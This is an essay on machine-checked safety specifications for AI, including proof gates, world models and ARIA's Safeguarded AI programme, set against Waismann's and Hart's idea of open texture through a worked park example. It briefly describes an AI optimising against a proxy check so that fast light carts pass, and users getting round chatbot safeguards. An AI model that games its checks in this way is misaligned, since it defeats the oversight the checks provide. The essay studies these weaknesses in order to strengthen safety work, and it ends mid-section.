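# Open texture and unforeseen cases in machine-checked AI safety specifications

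## What a proof gate checks and what open texture means

A proof-gated AI system may act only when a checking program confirms a proof that the action satisfies a formal safety rule. The AI that proposes the action can be large, opaque and unreliable, because safety depends on the proof that comes with the proposal and on a checker small enough for people to read in full. Engineers have long used mathematical proof to rule out faults in aircraft controllers and operating-system kernels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the practice to AI systems in general and named this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Its main objection to testing is that tests can find faults but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

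A formal safety rule still has to use terms about the world, such as "harm", "person" or "vehicle", and somebody has to define them. However carefully they do so, a case may arise that the definition did not provide for. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this possibility *open texture*, and H.L.A. Hart brought the term into legal theory, where the standard example is a sign that bans vehicles from a park. A program that checks proofs applies the definition it has even to an unforeseen case, which a judge could stop and think about.

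### One action, from plan to execution

Suppose that a city uses an AI system to dispatch machines to a park: mowers, delivery carts, walking aids that the park lends to visitors. The city's rule is "no vehicle may enter while the park is open". The engineers who put the rule into formal language had to say what a vehicle is, and they settled on anything powered and heavier than 30 kg:

$$\text{vehicle}(x) \iff \text{powered}(x) \wedge \text{mass}(x) > 30\ \text{kg}$$

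A *predicate* is a term, like vehicle(x), that is true or false of each object. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which of the system's effects are acceptable. For the park, the specification is that there is no machine x and no time t such that x is a vehicle, the park is open at t, and x enters at t.

At 17:50 the AI proposes to send a 180 kg electric mower from the depot to the south lawn. The park closes at 18:00.

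Sensors, inventory records and the posted timetable first turn the real situation into entries a program can use: the mower is powered, its mass is 180 kg, it is at the depot, and the time is 17:50. This link from real situations to formal states is called the *abstraction map*. Every later step uses only these entries.

The possible consequences then come from the *world model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings and how the system's actions change them. The park's world model contains a street map and a range of speeds for each machine. It predicts that the mower will reach the park entrance 12 to 15 minutes after departure, between 18:02 and 18:05.

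The AI, or a second AI that specialises in proofs, now writes an argument from these premises. The mower reaches the entrance at 18:02 at the earliest and the park is open only until 18:00, so no vehicle enters while the park is open. An argument written in a form that a simple program can check is called a *certificate*. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) takes the idea from "certifying algorithms", which return each answer with enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that although finding a proof may take a powerful AI, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one.

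The *verifier* confirms that each line of the certificate follows from the world model, the specification or earlier lines. Then the *proof gate*, the component between the AI and the machines, releases the command, and the mower leaves.

Had the AI proposed to leave at 17:40, the mower would have arrived by 17:55, no valid certificate would exist, and the gate would have held the command back. A departure at 17:47 fails as well. Arrival would fall between 17:59 and 18:02, and although the mower might well come after closing time, the proof has to cover every outcome that the model allows. Where this is too strict, a certificate can prove a bound on a probability instead. Dalrymple's thesis contains an example for harm in general, which in simplified notation reads:

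$$\Pr\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v)\ \text{if the AI acts}\ \wedge\ \neg\text{Harmed}(v)\ \text{if it does nothing}\big) < 10^{-4}$$

Under the formula, the chance that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. Most of the formula is standard mathematics, but somebody has to define "harmed", just as somebody has to define "vehicle" in a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

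The park system checks one action at a time. In Dalrymple's main design, the proof covers an entire controller, under every starting condition in a stated family, before anyone deploys it. He also describes an arrangement closer to the park's, in which the verifier must certify each action before it goes out. If certification fails or runs out of time, a simpler backup controller takes over.

### What the certificate is relative to

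The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues say so openly, and their formal definition makes it easy to see why. Let S be the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A world model is then a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system may observe and what state may come next. It returns a set because modellers often cannot justify a single distribution, for instance over what pedestrians will do. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from past observations and actions. The specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range.

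So the proof gate's inputs are a policy and a world model, not the real park. If the depot's records understate the mower's top speed, the certificate for the 17:50 departure is still valid, but the 180 kg mower drives in among the visitors at 17:57.

To limit this risk, the definition also requires the model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to carry the remaining doubt through to the result. Suppose the specification looks n steps ahead, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy with a proof of safety relative to the model then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

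$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million leaves 99.9%. An ε of one in a thousand leaves about 37%.

This helps less with unforeseen cases. An engineer can estimate ε for wheel slip or sensor noise from records, but it is much harder to estimate how often a kind of thing that the model has no entry for will appear. ε also measures only errors in the world model. If the model describes the park perfectly but the definition of "vehicle" picks out the wrong machines, the verdict will be wrong even though ε is zero.

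A broader objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right for the beliefs that the modellers wrote down, such as a speed limit, which an auditor can challenge. But if nobody thought of a factor, the model contains no statement about it for an auditor to challenge.

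### Vagueness, ambiguity, proof errors and open texture

Hart introduced the park rule in a 1958 article. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, he was arguing against the legal realists. Hart thought many of them had spent so long on difficult appeals that they took legal rules in general to be indeterminate. He replied that a rule has a *core* of cases it plainly covers, surrounded by a *penumbra* of cases where its application is in doubt. An ordinary car is in the core of "no vehicles in the park", while roller skates and toy cars are in the penumbra. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly drew the example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), where the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an airplane was a vehicle under a statute about taking stolen vehicles across state lines. Hart's opponent Lon Fuller doubted that words alone settle even the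 core. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial.

On paper, the engineers' definition has no penumbra, because anything with a known mass and power source either is a vehicle or is not. Schauer observes that a legal term can have a plain technical meaning among lawyers that differs from ordinary usage. "Vehicle" in the specification is an extreme case, since its meaning is the formula and a visitor's sense of what counts as a vehicle does not affect the verdict.

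That precision does remove *vagueness*, which is present uncertainty about where a term stops applying. If the city had banned "heavy machines", everyone would agree about a toy and a truck, but nobody could say at what weight a machine becomes heavy. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree in edge cases about whether someone has been harmed. A limit of 30 kg is somewhat arbitrary, but it leaves no doubt about a 29 kg machine.

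A word is *ambiguous* when it has separate meanings, each of which may be precise. "Open" could mean that someone has unlocked the entrance, or that visiting hours have begun. If a gardener unlocks at 6:00 and visitors may come from 8:00, a mower that arrives at 7:00 breaks the rule on one reading but not the other. Drafters must pick one reading to write the rule in a formal language, but they may not pick the one the city meant.

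An *error in a proof* is a step that does not follow. Suppose a certificate shows that the mower stays outside from 17:50 to 17:55 and concludes that it stays outside until 18:00. A correct verifier rejects this. The remaining danger is a bug in the verifier or a false axiom. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, therefore describes stored theorems as true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". The usual remedy is to keep the verifier small and scrutinise it closely.

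Suppose somebody arrives in a powered exoskeleton that weighs 32 kg. This is a case of open texture because the engineers who set the 30 kg threshold had mowers and carts in mind and never pictured a motor that a person wears. The rule is not vague, since 32 is more than 30, or ambiguous, since "powered" has one meaning here and the exoskeleton has a motor. The proof that the exoskeleton is a vehicle contains no error. More care with the threshold, the reading or the proof would not have brought the case to the engineers' notice.

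### Three unforeseen cases in the park

An *unforeseen case* is a situation that the drafters did not consider when they wrote the specification or the world model. The park system encounters three such cases.

A disabled visitor is wearing the exoskeleton, which belongs to the park's loan desk outside the entrance. At 11:00 the AI proposes to clear it for entry. The exoskeleton is powered and weighs 32 kg, so it counts as a vehicle, and the park is open, so no certificate exists and the gate refuses. Even if the engineers had exempted powered wheelchairs by name, the exemption would not cover the exoskeleton. The refusal is a mistake that harms the visitor, although people who design gates tend to treat refusal as the cautious outcome.

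A delivery cart produces the opposite error. It weighs 25 kg, makes no noise, emits no exhaust and moves at 40 km/h. It does not meet the definition of a vehicle, so the certificate is trivial and the gate lets it in among pedestrians. At full speed it carries about 1,540 joules of kinetic energy, roughly nine times as much as the 180 kg mower at walking pace. The engineers had used mass as a proxy for danger, which works as long as light machines are slow.

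Optimisation, and not only chance, can bring such a cart to the park. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for a complex predicate can match people's judgement well in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises against the proxy. An AI that has to deliver parcels quickly under this rule will tend to choose fast 25 kg carts, because those are the ones that pass. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so its designers should assume that conditions will shift.

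Whether the gate should have let the cart in depends on the rule's purpose, which the formula doesn't record. If the city wanted to keep out noise and fumes, it should welcome a cart like this. If it wanted to protect people on foot, the cart's silence makes it more dangerous.

The third case is a drone that hovers over the lawn during opening hours and is heavy enough to count as a vehicle. The definition of "vehicle" covers the drone, but the world model fails because it is a flat map, with east and north coordinates and no height. Whether the drone has entered the park depends on where the abstraction map gets positions, and nobody chose that source with drones in mind. If positions come from satellite navigation, the drone is within the boundary and has entered, but if they come from sensors at the entrances, the drone is not in the park, because it never passed a sensor.

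The engineers had a good reason to leave height out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make a specification easier to express and verify but less accurate, and for mowers, omitting height lost no accuracy. The judges in *McBoyle* could ask whether flight made a difference, but no formula in a model without height can express that question.

### Where the approach stands

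The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, published the programme's original thesis in February 2024. He wanted to show that a "gatekeeper" workflow could safeguard AI across many valuable uses, possibly including electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. One part of the programme would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, another would train AI systems to pass the checks, and a third would test the results in industry. More broadly, he hoped the leading players in AI would agree to use the most powerful systems only inside assemblies with quantitative guarantees. By April 2025, nine research teams were working on the applications part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding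 to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The agency changed course that November. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part just before applications closed. Each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought that many of the abilities ARIA had meant to fund would soon arrive by default. The £18m set aside for that work went to the tools. ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, and that this had proved false. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

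Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds a political reason, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme, which runs to the end of 2027, now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write proof-carrying software and models. The gate remains as one application among several, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose joint behaviour is certified. This is a considerable retreat from the original ambition, but it comes from changed views about AI progress and politics, not from any finding that the gate fails.

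In the new thesis, Ammann writes that as proof search grows in scale, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must therefore understand and audit with care. If proofs become easy to produce and verifiers reliable, most of what can still go wrong in the park will come from the 30 kg threshold and the map without height.

Cybersecurity probably makes the problem milder. Engineers designed memory addresses, packets and encryption keys to fit definitions, so these produce unforeseen cases less often than objects in a park do. The record is also encouraging. Ammann cites a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for cybersecurity projects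 requires applicants to back the key security properties of their software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

Those assumptions can still omit something. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. The best-known attack of this general kind, Rowhammer, accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof about a program usually assumes that a memory cell keeps its value until the program writes to it. A model with that assumption cannot represent Rowhammer, just as the flat map cannot represent the drone.

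## Whether a definition can settle every case in advance

After the exoskeleton case, the park's engineers could list every machine on the market and write a clause for each, expanding their one-line definition of "vehicle" to forty pages. Waismann argued that for most terms about the physical world, this work would never be finished. Hart thought legislators could end it by fixing a definition and applying it whatever cases arose, but that they would regret some of the results. A proof gate applies its definitions in this way, so Hart's argument bears on it more directly than Waismann's, although Waismann's explains why the regrettable cases arise.

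### Waismann's argument

Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who held that the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it. At a symposium in July 1945 he attacked a version of this view that treated a statement about a cat as equivalent to a set of statements about what people would see, hear and feel. He had coined the German phrase *Porosität der Begriffe*, "porosity of concepts", and a fellow speaker, William Kneale, suggested "open texture" as the English translation.

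*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) sets out the argument that people cannot fully verify statements because they cannot fully define the terms, and cannot fully define the terms because they cannot fully describe the things those terms refer to.

You can describe a triangle completely by giving the lengths of its sides, but you can always add to a description of a chair, with facts about its material, its history or its relation to other objects. Waismann summarized this in a 1946 paper as "Any real thing is inexhaustible" (quoted in Bix, 1991, *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*).

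A definition specifies only some of a thing's features. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes at length an example from Waismann in which chemists define gold by the characteristic lines of its spectrum. They then find a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but gives off a new kind of radiation. It has the right spectrum, so under the literal definition it is gold. But the chemists had wanted to distinguish gold from other metals and alloys, and nobody had thought about radiation, so they now have to decide whether to keep the definition. Similarly, the park engineers' formula gives an answer about the exoskeleton, but that answer makes them doubt the formula.

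Suppose you want to verify that there is a cat next door. You look at the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. You could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and nothing in the earlier use of "cat" settles which. Since such a surprise could always follow, no finite series of checks can conclusively verify the statement.

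Waismann anticipated the objection that such things do not happen. He agreed, but replied that they might, and that was enough for him because he was attacking a claim about complete verification. An engineer would want more than a possibility before spending money on the problem. Shapiro and Roberts give a case that did happen, taken from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. "Mother" used to be a clear word because the woman who produced the egg also carried the foetus. Technology has made it possible for these to be two different women, and the old use of the word does not settle which of them is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts observe that in such cases, people who use a term assume something that turns out to be false. The park's engineers assumed that a machine and a person are separate objects, and that light machines are slow. The exoskeleton falsifies the first assumption and the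 fast 25 kg cart falsifies the second.

Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness" and wrote that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Ogleznev adds that the possibility of vagueness is not a kind of vagueness, just as the possibility of error is not a kind of error. With a vague word such as "heavy", people know where the doubt lies and can draw a line there. To do the same for open texture, drafters would need to know beforehand which feature will cause the doubt, but then the case would not be unforeseen. Once a case has turned up, as Shapiro and Roberts note, the remedy is easy. People can decide it one way or the other, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". But the new definition still leaves other features unexamined.

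Philosophers who follow Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke would dispute the gold example. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and on this view "gold" always referred to whatever has that underlying nature. The strange radiation would then raise a question for physicists but give no reason to doubt what the word means. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, though they point out that it is hard to say which terms people intend to work this way. The dispute hardly matters for the park example, because open texture is most plausible for artefacts such as cars and tables, and science will not discover a true nature of vehicles. "Harm" is less clear-cut, since doctors do discover injuries that nobody suspected, but those discoveries do not show which injuries a rule should forbid.

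*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes another criticism that seems fairer, which is that Waismann does not properly separate the semantic question of whether a word applies from the epistemic question of whether anyone can know that it does. In a proof gate, either problem can occur without the other. If the depot's scale is broken, the mower still has a definite mass, but the system has no record of it. If the exoskeleton arrives with perfect records, the system has every fact its designers meant it to use, but whether the city's ban should apply is still an open question.

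### Hart's two reasons

Hart put Waismann's idea to a different use. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that we shouldn't even want a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance, because legislators are "men, not gods" and work under two handicaps.

One is relative ignorance of fact. Hart imagined a world with a finite number of features, in which legislators know every feature and every way the features can combine. They could provide for each combination in advance, and nobody would have to make a fresh choice when applying a rule. He called this a world fit for "mechanical" jurisprudence and said it is plainly not ours. It is, however, a fair description of the park's world model. The engineers chose a finite list of variables, and the model's states are the combinations of their values, so a verifier can apply rules mechanically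 there.

The other handicap is relative indeterminacy of aim. When legislators ban vehicles from the park, they have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they have decided that peace and quiet is worth excluding them. They have not decided whether it is worth excluding a child's electric toy car, because the question never came up. When the toy car appears, somebody has to weigh the quiet against the children's enjoyment, and that decision makes the aim more definite.

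Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, relates readings of Hart like this one to an example by the logician Rudolf Carnap. Karl uses the German word *Mensch*, "human being", without trouble. If someone asked him whether it would apply to a cross between a man and a lion, he would have no answer ready, since he has never needed one. On that point, his meaning is unclear even to him. A city council that approved the 30 kg definition is in the same position with regard to exoskeletons. The council never decided whether the definition covers them, so the engineers could not find out by interviewing every member and reading the minutes of every meeting.

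Hart presents the unsettled aim as a result of ignorance of future cases, but removing that ignorance would not by itself settle the aim. Suppose that an AI gave the city an accurate list of the ten thousand kinds of machine that will come to the park over the next twenty years. The city would still have to decide whether to allow each one. For the exoskeleton, the list would not settle how to weigh a disabled visitor's access against the risk of motor-driven limbs in a crowd.

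Legislators can avoid these later choices through what Hart calls formalism. They take certain features of the plain case, treat them as necessary and sufficient, and apply the rule to everything that has them, regardless of other facts or the consequences. The 30 kg definition works this way. Hart grants that the method provides certainty and predictability, but legislators who use it settle future cases "in the dark", and the rule then covers some cases they would have excluded had they seen them.

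Hart thought this drawback was more serious in some areas than in others. Very few circumstances would change most people's view of a killing, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are fairly simple to state, so legislators can forbid killing by a fixed rule without prejudging much. "Reasonable care" does not suit a fixed rule, because sensible precautions, and what people must give up to take them, vary too much from case to case. By this test, "no machine may strike a person" is a better candidate for a fixed definition than "no vehicle may enter the park". The engineers could imagine a few acceptable collisions, but far fewer than there are acceptable machines above 30 kg.

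### What Bix and Schauer dispute

Waismann and Hart had different kinds of unforeseen cases in mind. Bix points out that Waismann meant experiences that nobody can now imagine, whereas Hart's legislators were thinking about cars and could easily have thought of skateboards or golf carts. Bix then imagines a drafter who spends many hours listing objects that might turn up in a park and writing a clause for each. The cases this drafter still missed would come close to the kind Waismann meant.

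The exoskeleton and the 25 kg cart are surprises of Hart's kind. Somebody could have thought of them, so more work on the definition would have helped, and Waismann's argument does not justify stopping at a one-line definition. The difference between Hart's kind of surprise and Waismann's seems to be one of degree, though. As the drafters remove the easy surprises, the remaining ones are harder to imagine and take more effort to find.

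Bix also doubts that Hart's conclusion depends on a theory of language. If a friend in the park calls a skateboard a vehicle, her usage is a little odd, but everyone understands her and it doesn't matter exactly where the word stops applying. That boundary becomes important in a ban on vehicles, because people have to act on the ban repeatedly. At times Hart also concedes that judges could apply rules without discretion by attaching necessary and sufficient conditions to each term, but he objects that this would turn out badly. Bix therefore reads him as making a policy argument for discretion, and finds that he asserts the open texture of language more than he argues for it.

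On this reading, Hart gives a reason to expect a gate with fixed definitions to make bad decisions in new cases, more of them in some fields than in others. He does not prove that such a gate is impossible or confused. His claim is weaker, but engineers can do more with it because they can review a gate's past refusals and clearances and count the ones they regret.

Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects Hart's further claim that the open texture of law makes legal rules necessarily *defeasible*, meaning that any rule stays open to exceptions nobody has listed. If Hart were right, a judge who admitted the exoskeleton as an unwritten exception would only be doing what legal rules always allow. Schauer replies that some rules in some legal systems are defeasible and others are not. A legal system can make its rules defeasible or decline to, and nothing in the nature of law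 or of rules requires either choice. His argument does not remove the open texture that a rule inherits from the words in it.

If Schauer is right, a rule that a gate applies without any unlisted exceptions is still a valid rule, and nobody can show from the idea of a rule alone that the gate needs an override. The city has to decide whether to allow one by comparing the harm from mistaken refusals with the harm from people or AI systems abusing an override. Forbidding exceptions does not ensure that the rule will keep matching its purpose. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), which Thornton quotes, Schauer wrote that rules that now fit their background justifications may stop fitting them, so that even "the most precise of rules is potentially imprecise".

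### The reply from formal methods

Many legal writers use "open texture" as another name for vagueness. Schauer complains about this and partly blames Hart, who wrote of "vagueness or 'open texture'" as if the two might be the same. If they were, the engineers' formula would already have solved the problem.

A researcher in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, could argue that if the words of ordinary law have a penumbra, that is a reason to write rules in a language without one. A formal predicate has no penumbra because it returns true or false for every state of the model.

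This is correct as a claim about the model, and Waismann would have agreed. He held that mathematical concepts have a closed texture, and "powered and heavier than 30 kg" is a mathematical concept if it is a condition on entries in a table. Some terms outside mathematics may also be closed. Ogleznev mentions Kyle Wallace's suggestion that expressions of measurement are closed. If so, engineers could try to define their terms using only masses, speeds and distances.

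The gate controls machines in a park, however, and the abstraction map has to turn each machine into entries first. The loan desk's inventory lists a lighter exoskeleton at 20 kg, so it is not a vehicle. A scale in the path at the entrance reads 95 kg because it also weighs the 75 kg wearer, so the exoskeleton is a vehicle. The formula is the same and both numbers are accurate, but they are the masses of different objects. The engineers never had to decide which object they meant when the machine was a mower.

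"Powered" is similarly unclear if someone arrives in a suit whose springs store energy from the wearer's steps. The engineers could define "powered" as "has a motor" and then define "motor", but every new definition contains terms that a person or a sensor must apply to real things. At some point, a clerk or a classifier has to make an entry without a further definition to go by.

So the doubt that Hart located in the penumbra now arises in the abstraction map, where people are less likely to notice it. A judge who is unsure whether a toy car is a vehicle knows that she is unsure, but an abstraction map that assigns a state to everything also assigns one to the exoskeleton, with no sign of doubt unless its designers included a way to flag unfamiliar objects. Without such a flag, the verifier uses that state like any other, and its inferences are valid even though the classification is doubtful.

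### Two machines with the same entry

This difficulty can be stated exactly. Let W be the set of real cases, S the set of states in the model, and α the abstraction map, which assigns a state α(w) to each case w. Let V(w) be the verdict that w deserves, either "admit" or "refuse". Let P be any rule that assigns one of these verdicts to each state. The system's verdict on w is then P(α(w)).

Now suppose that two cases share a state but deserve different verdicts:

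$$\alpha(w_1) = \alpha(w_2) \quad\text{and}\quad V(w_1) \neq V(w_2)$$

Then no predicate on states gets both right. Because the states are equal, P must return the same value for both:

$$P(\alpha(w_1)) = P(\alpha(w_2))$$

The system gives the two cases one verdict, they deserve two, and so it is wrong about one of them.

For example, let w₁ be the visitor in the 32 kg exoskeleton, and let w₂ be a delivery cart that also weighs 32 kg and drives at 40 km/h. Assume that the city, if asked, would admit the visitor and refuse the cart. The inventory lists both as "powered, 32 kg", and their other entries match. The present definition refuses both, which is wrong for the visitor. Raising the threshold to 35 kg would admit both, which is wrong for the cart. Any other formula over the same entries, however long, makes one of these two mistakes.

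A more capable AI cannot help by searching for better proofs, since any certificate that clears the exoskeleton also clears the cart. Randomizing the gate's decision does not help either. If the gate admits this state with probability p, its decision is correct for the exoskeleton with probability p and for the cart with probability 1 − p, which always add up to 1.

Over many cases, the engineers can at least choose which mistakes to make. Suppose that among the cases in state s, a(s) deserve admission and r(s) deserve refusal. The smallest number of wrong verdicts that any predicate can achieve is

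$$\sum_{s \in S} \min\big(a(s),\, r(s)\big)$$

If 40 exoskeletons and 10 carts arrive in one summer with the same entry, a gate that refuses them all makes 40 mistakes and a gate that admits them all makes 10. No predicate on that state makes fewer than 10, because it must treat all 50 alike. The 10 mistakes may still be worse than the 40, since a fast cart among pedestrians may do more harm than several wrongly refused exoskeletons.

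The obvious repair is to record more. The engineers could add a variable for whether a person is wearing the machine, so that the exoskeleton becomes "powered, 32 kg, worn" and the cart becomes "powered, 32 kg, not worn". A new definition then handles both correctly:

$$\text{vehicle}(x) \iff \text{powered}(x) \wedge \text{mass}(x) > 30\ \text{kg} \wedge \neg\,\text{worn}(x)$$

The following week a courier arrives in a 32 kg powered suit that lets him run at 30 km/h. His entry matches the visitor's, and the city wants him out, so the engineers add a variable for top speed. Then someone arrives in a slow suit with a compressor so loud that it disturbs everyone on the lawn, and again the entry matches the visitor's.

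To know that they had finished, the engineers would have to show that no two cases share a state but deserve different verdicts. If no such pair is left, a perfect predicate exists, because P can return for each state the verdict that its cases have in common. But this condition depends on every case in W and the value of V for each. The engineers have no list of the cases that may come, which is Hart's ignorance of fact. For cases that the city never considered, V(w) may not exist yet, which is his indeterminacy of aim. When the engineers add "worn", they prove that one pair is gone but don't learn how many remain.

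The engineers could try to record enough detail that no two cases share a state, for example by including each machine's serial number. The result above would then not apply, but they would have to decide about each serial number separately, which they cannot do for machines that nobody has built. Definitions are useful because they treat many cases alike, but this means they sometimes group cases that should be treated differently. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce 1,048,576 combinations. Nobody at the city will consider each of them, so the engineers have to use a formula to settle most of them in bulk, which is what Hart meant by settling issues in the dark.

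Waismann's claim that descriptions are never complete implies that two machines with the same entry will differ in some further way, but the difference need not matter. Two mowers of the same make have different scratches, for example, which are irrelevant to the city. Waismann wrote, in a passage that Bix quotes, that a concept is good if it "fulfils the purpose for which it has been devised". So a definition may get every case right for as long as the park exists, although the engineers cannot prove beforehand that it will.

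In an artificial domain, a definition can sometimes settle every case in advance. For example, a program that filters eight-bit messages can record every bit, so each of the 256 possible messages has its own state. If the right verdict depends only on the bits, someone can decide all 256 cases beforehand. But if it also depends on who sent the message, two cases that need different verdicts can share a state.

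Open texture is different from logical incompleteness, the result that a sufficiently rich formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Waismann drew the distinction with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is hard to prove even though its terms are exact, whereas in the park example the proof is easy and the difficulty is deciding what the terms cover.

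### The dispute over formal verification for AI

Andrew Dickson's main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) concern facts about the physical world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive what will happen, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to get strong guarantees about the physical world. He concludes that people should be very sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon protect them from the major threats from AI.

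Nora Ammann, who later took over ARIA's programme, replied to Dickson and other critics in 2025. She defended guarantees that hold relative to an explicit world model. Both sides can therefore agree that a proof covers only the model. They still disagree about how good the models can become and how much a guarantee is worth when the model is imperfect.

Progress on that question would not settle whether to allow the exoskeleton. Even if Dickson is far too pessimistic and engineers build a model that predicts every movement in the park to the centimetre, the city would know how likely the exoskeleton is to knock somebody over but would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept so that a disabled visitor can reach the lawn. Dickson's objection is about ignorance of fact, so answering it completely would still leave the indeterminacy of aim.

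Dalrymple and colleagues' answer, that a world model at least makes assumptions explicit, has some force here too. The model's list of variables shows an auditor which facts can affect a verdict. Anyone who reads "powered, mass, position, time" can see that whether a person is wearing the machine doesn't affect the verdict, and can object before the first exoskeleton arrives. Neither a human gatekeeper nor a large neural network that judged each machine directly could supply such a list. But the gatekeeper can react to the motor on the visitor's legs even though nobody listed it.

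The explicitness also tends not to extend beyond the model. If a trained classifier makes the entries, no document records which real things it treats as the same. Yet the guarantee depends on the assumption that no two cases that deserve different verdicts receive the same state. The engineers could list this assumption among the certificate's premises. They could not prove it for a real park, but a visitor, a manufacturer or a rival AI could refute it with a single pair of cases, as the exoskeleton and the 32 kg cart do.

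## Choosing how to define each term

The park's engineers can choose what kind of definition to write, although no definition is sure to classify every future machine correctly. Their choice affects which mistakes the gate makes and how soon anyone notices them. They could set a measurable threshold, as they did with 30 kg, or a conservative bound, strict enough that whatever passes should be safe. They could also train a classifier on examples and use its output as the predicate, or write several definitions and require every action to satisfy the rule under all of them.

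### From "harm" to a term a program can check

"Harm" is harder to define than "vehicle". Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from an opaque network. Both approaches leave "harmful" vague. Suppose someone follows the chatbot's advice, leaves a secure job and ends up poorer but happier. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether the advice harmed her.

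Dalrymple and colleagues mainly avoid this problem by narrowing the term to a particular use. In automated medical research, a specification could limit how strongly a proposed molecule causes disease. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. Safety for a whole system can also be easier to define than correctness for its parts. For example, engineers can define what it means for a car not to collide with anything, even if they cannot formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian.

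The same paper ranks types of specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if developers implemented it successfully. The park examples here are illustrations.

| Level | Type of specification | Example for the park |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI dispatches whatever it likes |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system's safety | A panel reviews a week of dispatches |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model applies "no vehicles" |
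| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | "Powered and heavier than 30 kg" |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | A formula that calls a trained vehicle detector |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and people audit in full | An AI drafts forty clauses and engineers check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of every injury to visitors |
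| 7 | A complete encoding of what humans might want, in all contexts | Everything the city could ever want from its park |

Thresholds and conservative bounds belong on level 3, or on level 6 if they cover enough, and a classifier inside a formula belongs on level 4. A set of candidate definitions has no level, but Dalrymple and colleagues suggest separately that developers who struggle to write one adequate specification could use several, or a probability distribution over them.

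The ranking assumes that each type works, so it does not show the engineers which type is safest when it fails. A level 4 detector ranks above a level 3 formula, but an auditor can read the formula and object to it. Level 7 has a deeper problem, because if Hart was right that a council has not decided about exoskeletons until one turns up, nobody can encode everything the council wants beforehand.

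### A threshold for being on the ground

A threshold settles every case for which the system has the measurement. Manufacturers can build to it, and anyone who can take the measurement can predict the result. It fails when the measured quantity doesn't match the one the drafters cared about, as happened with an airliner in 1993.

Airliners have ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift after touchdown, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both help the aircraft stop but are dangerous in flight. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a climbing Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. Designers therefore need a definition of "on the ground" that a computer can apply.

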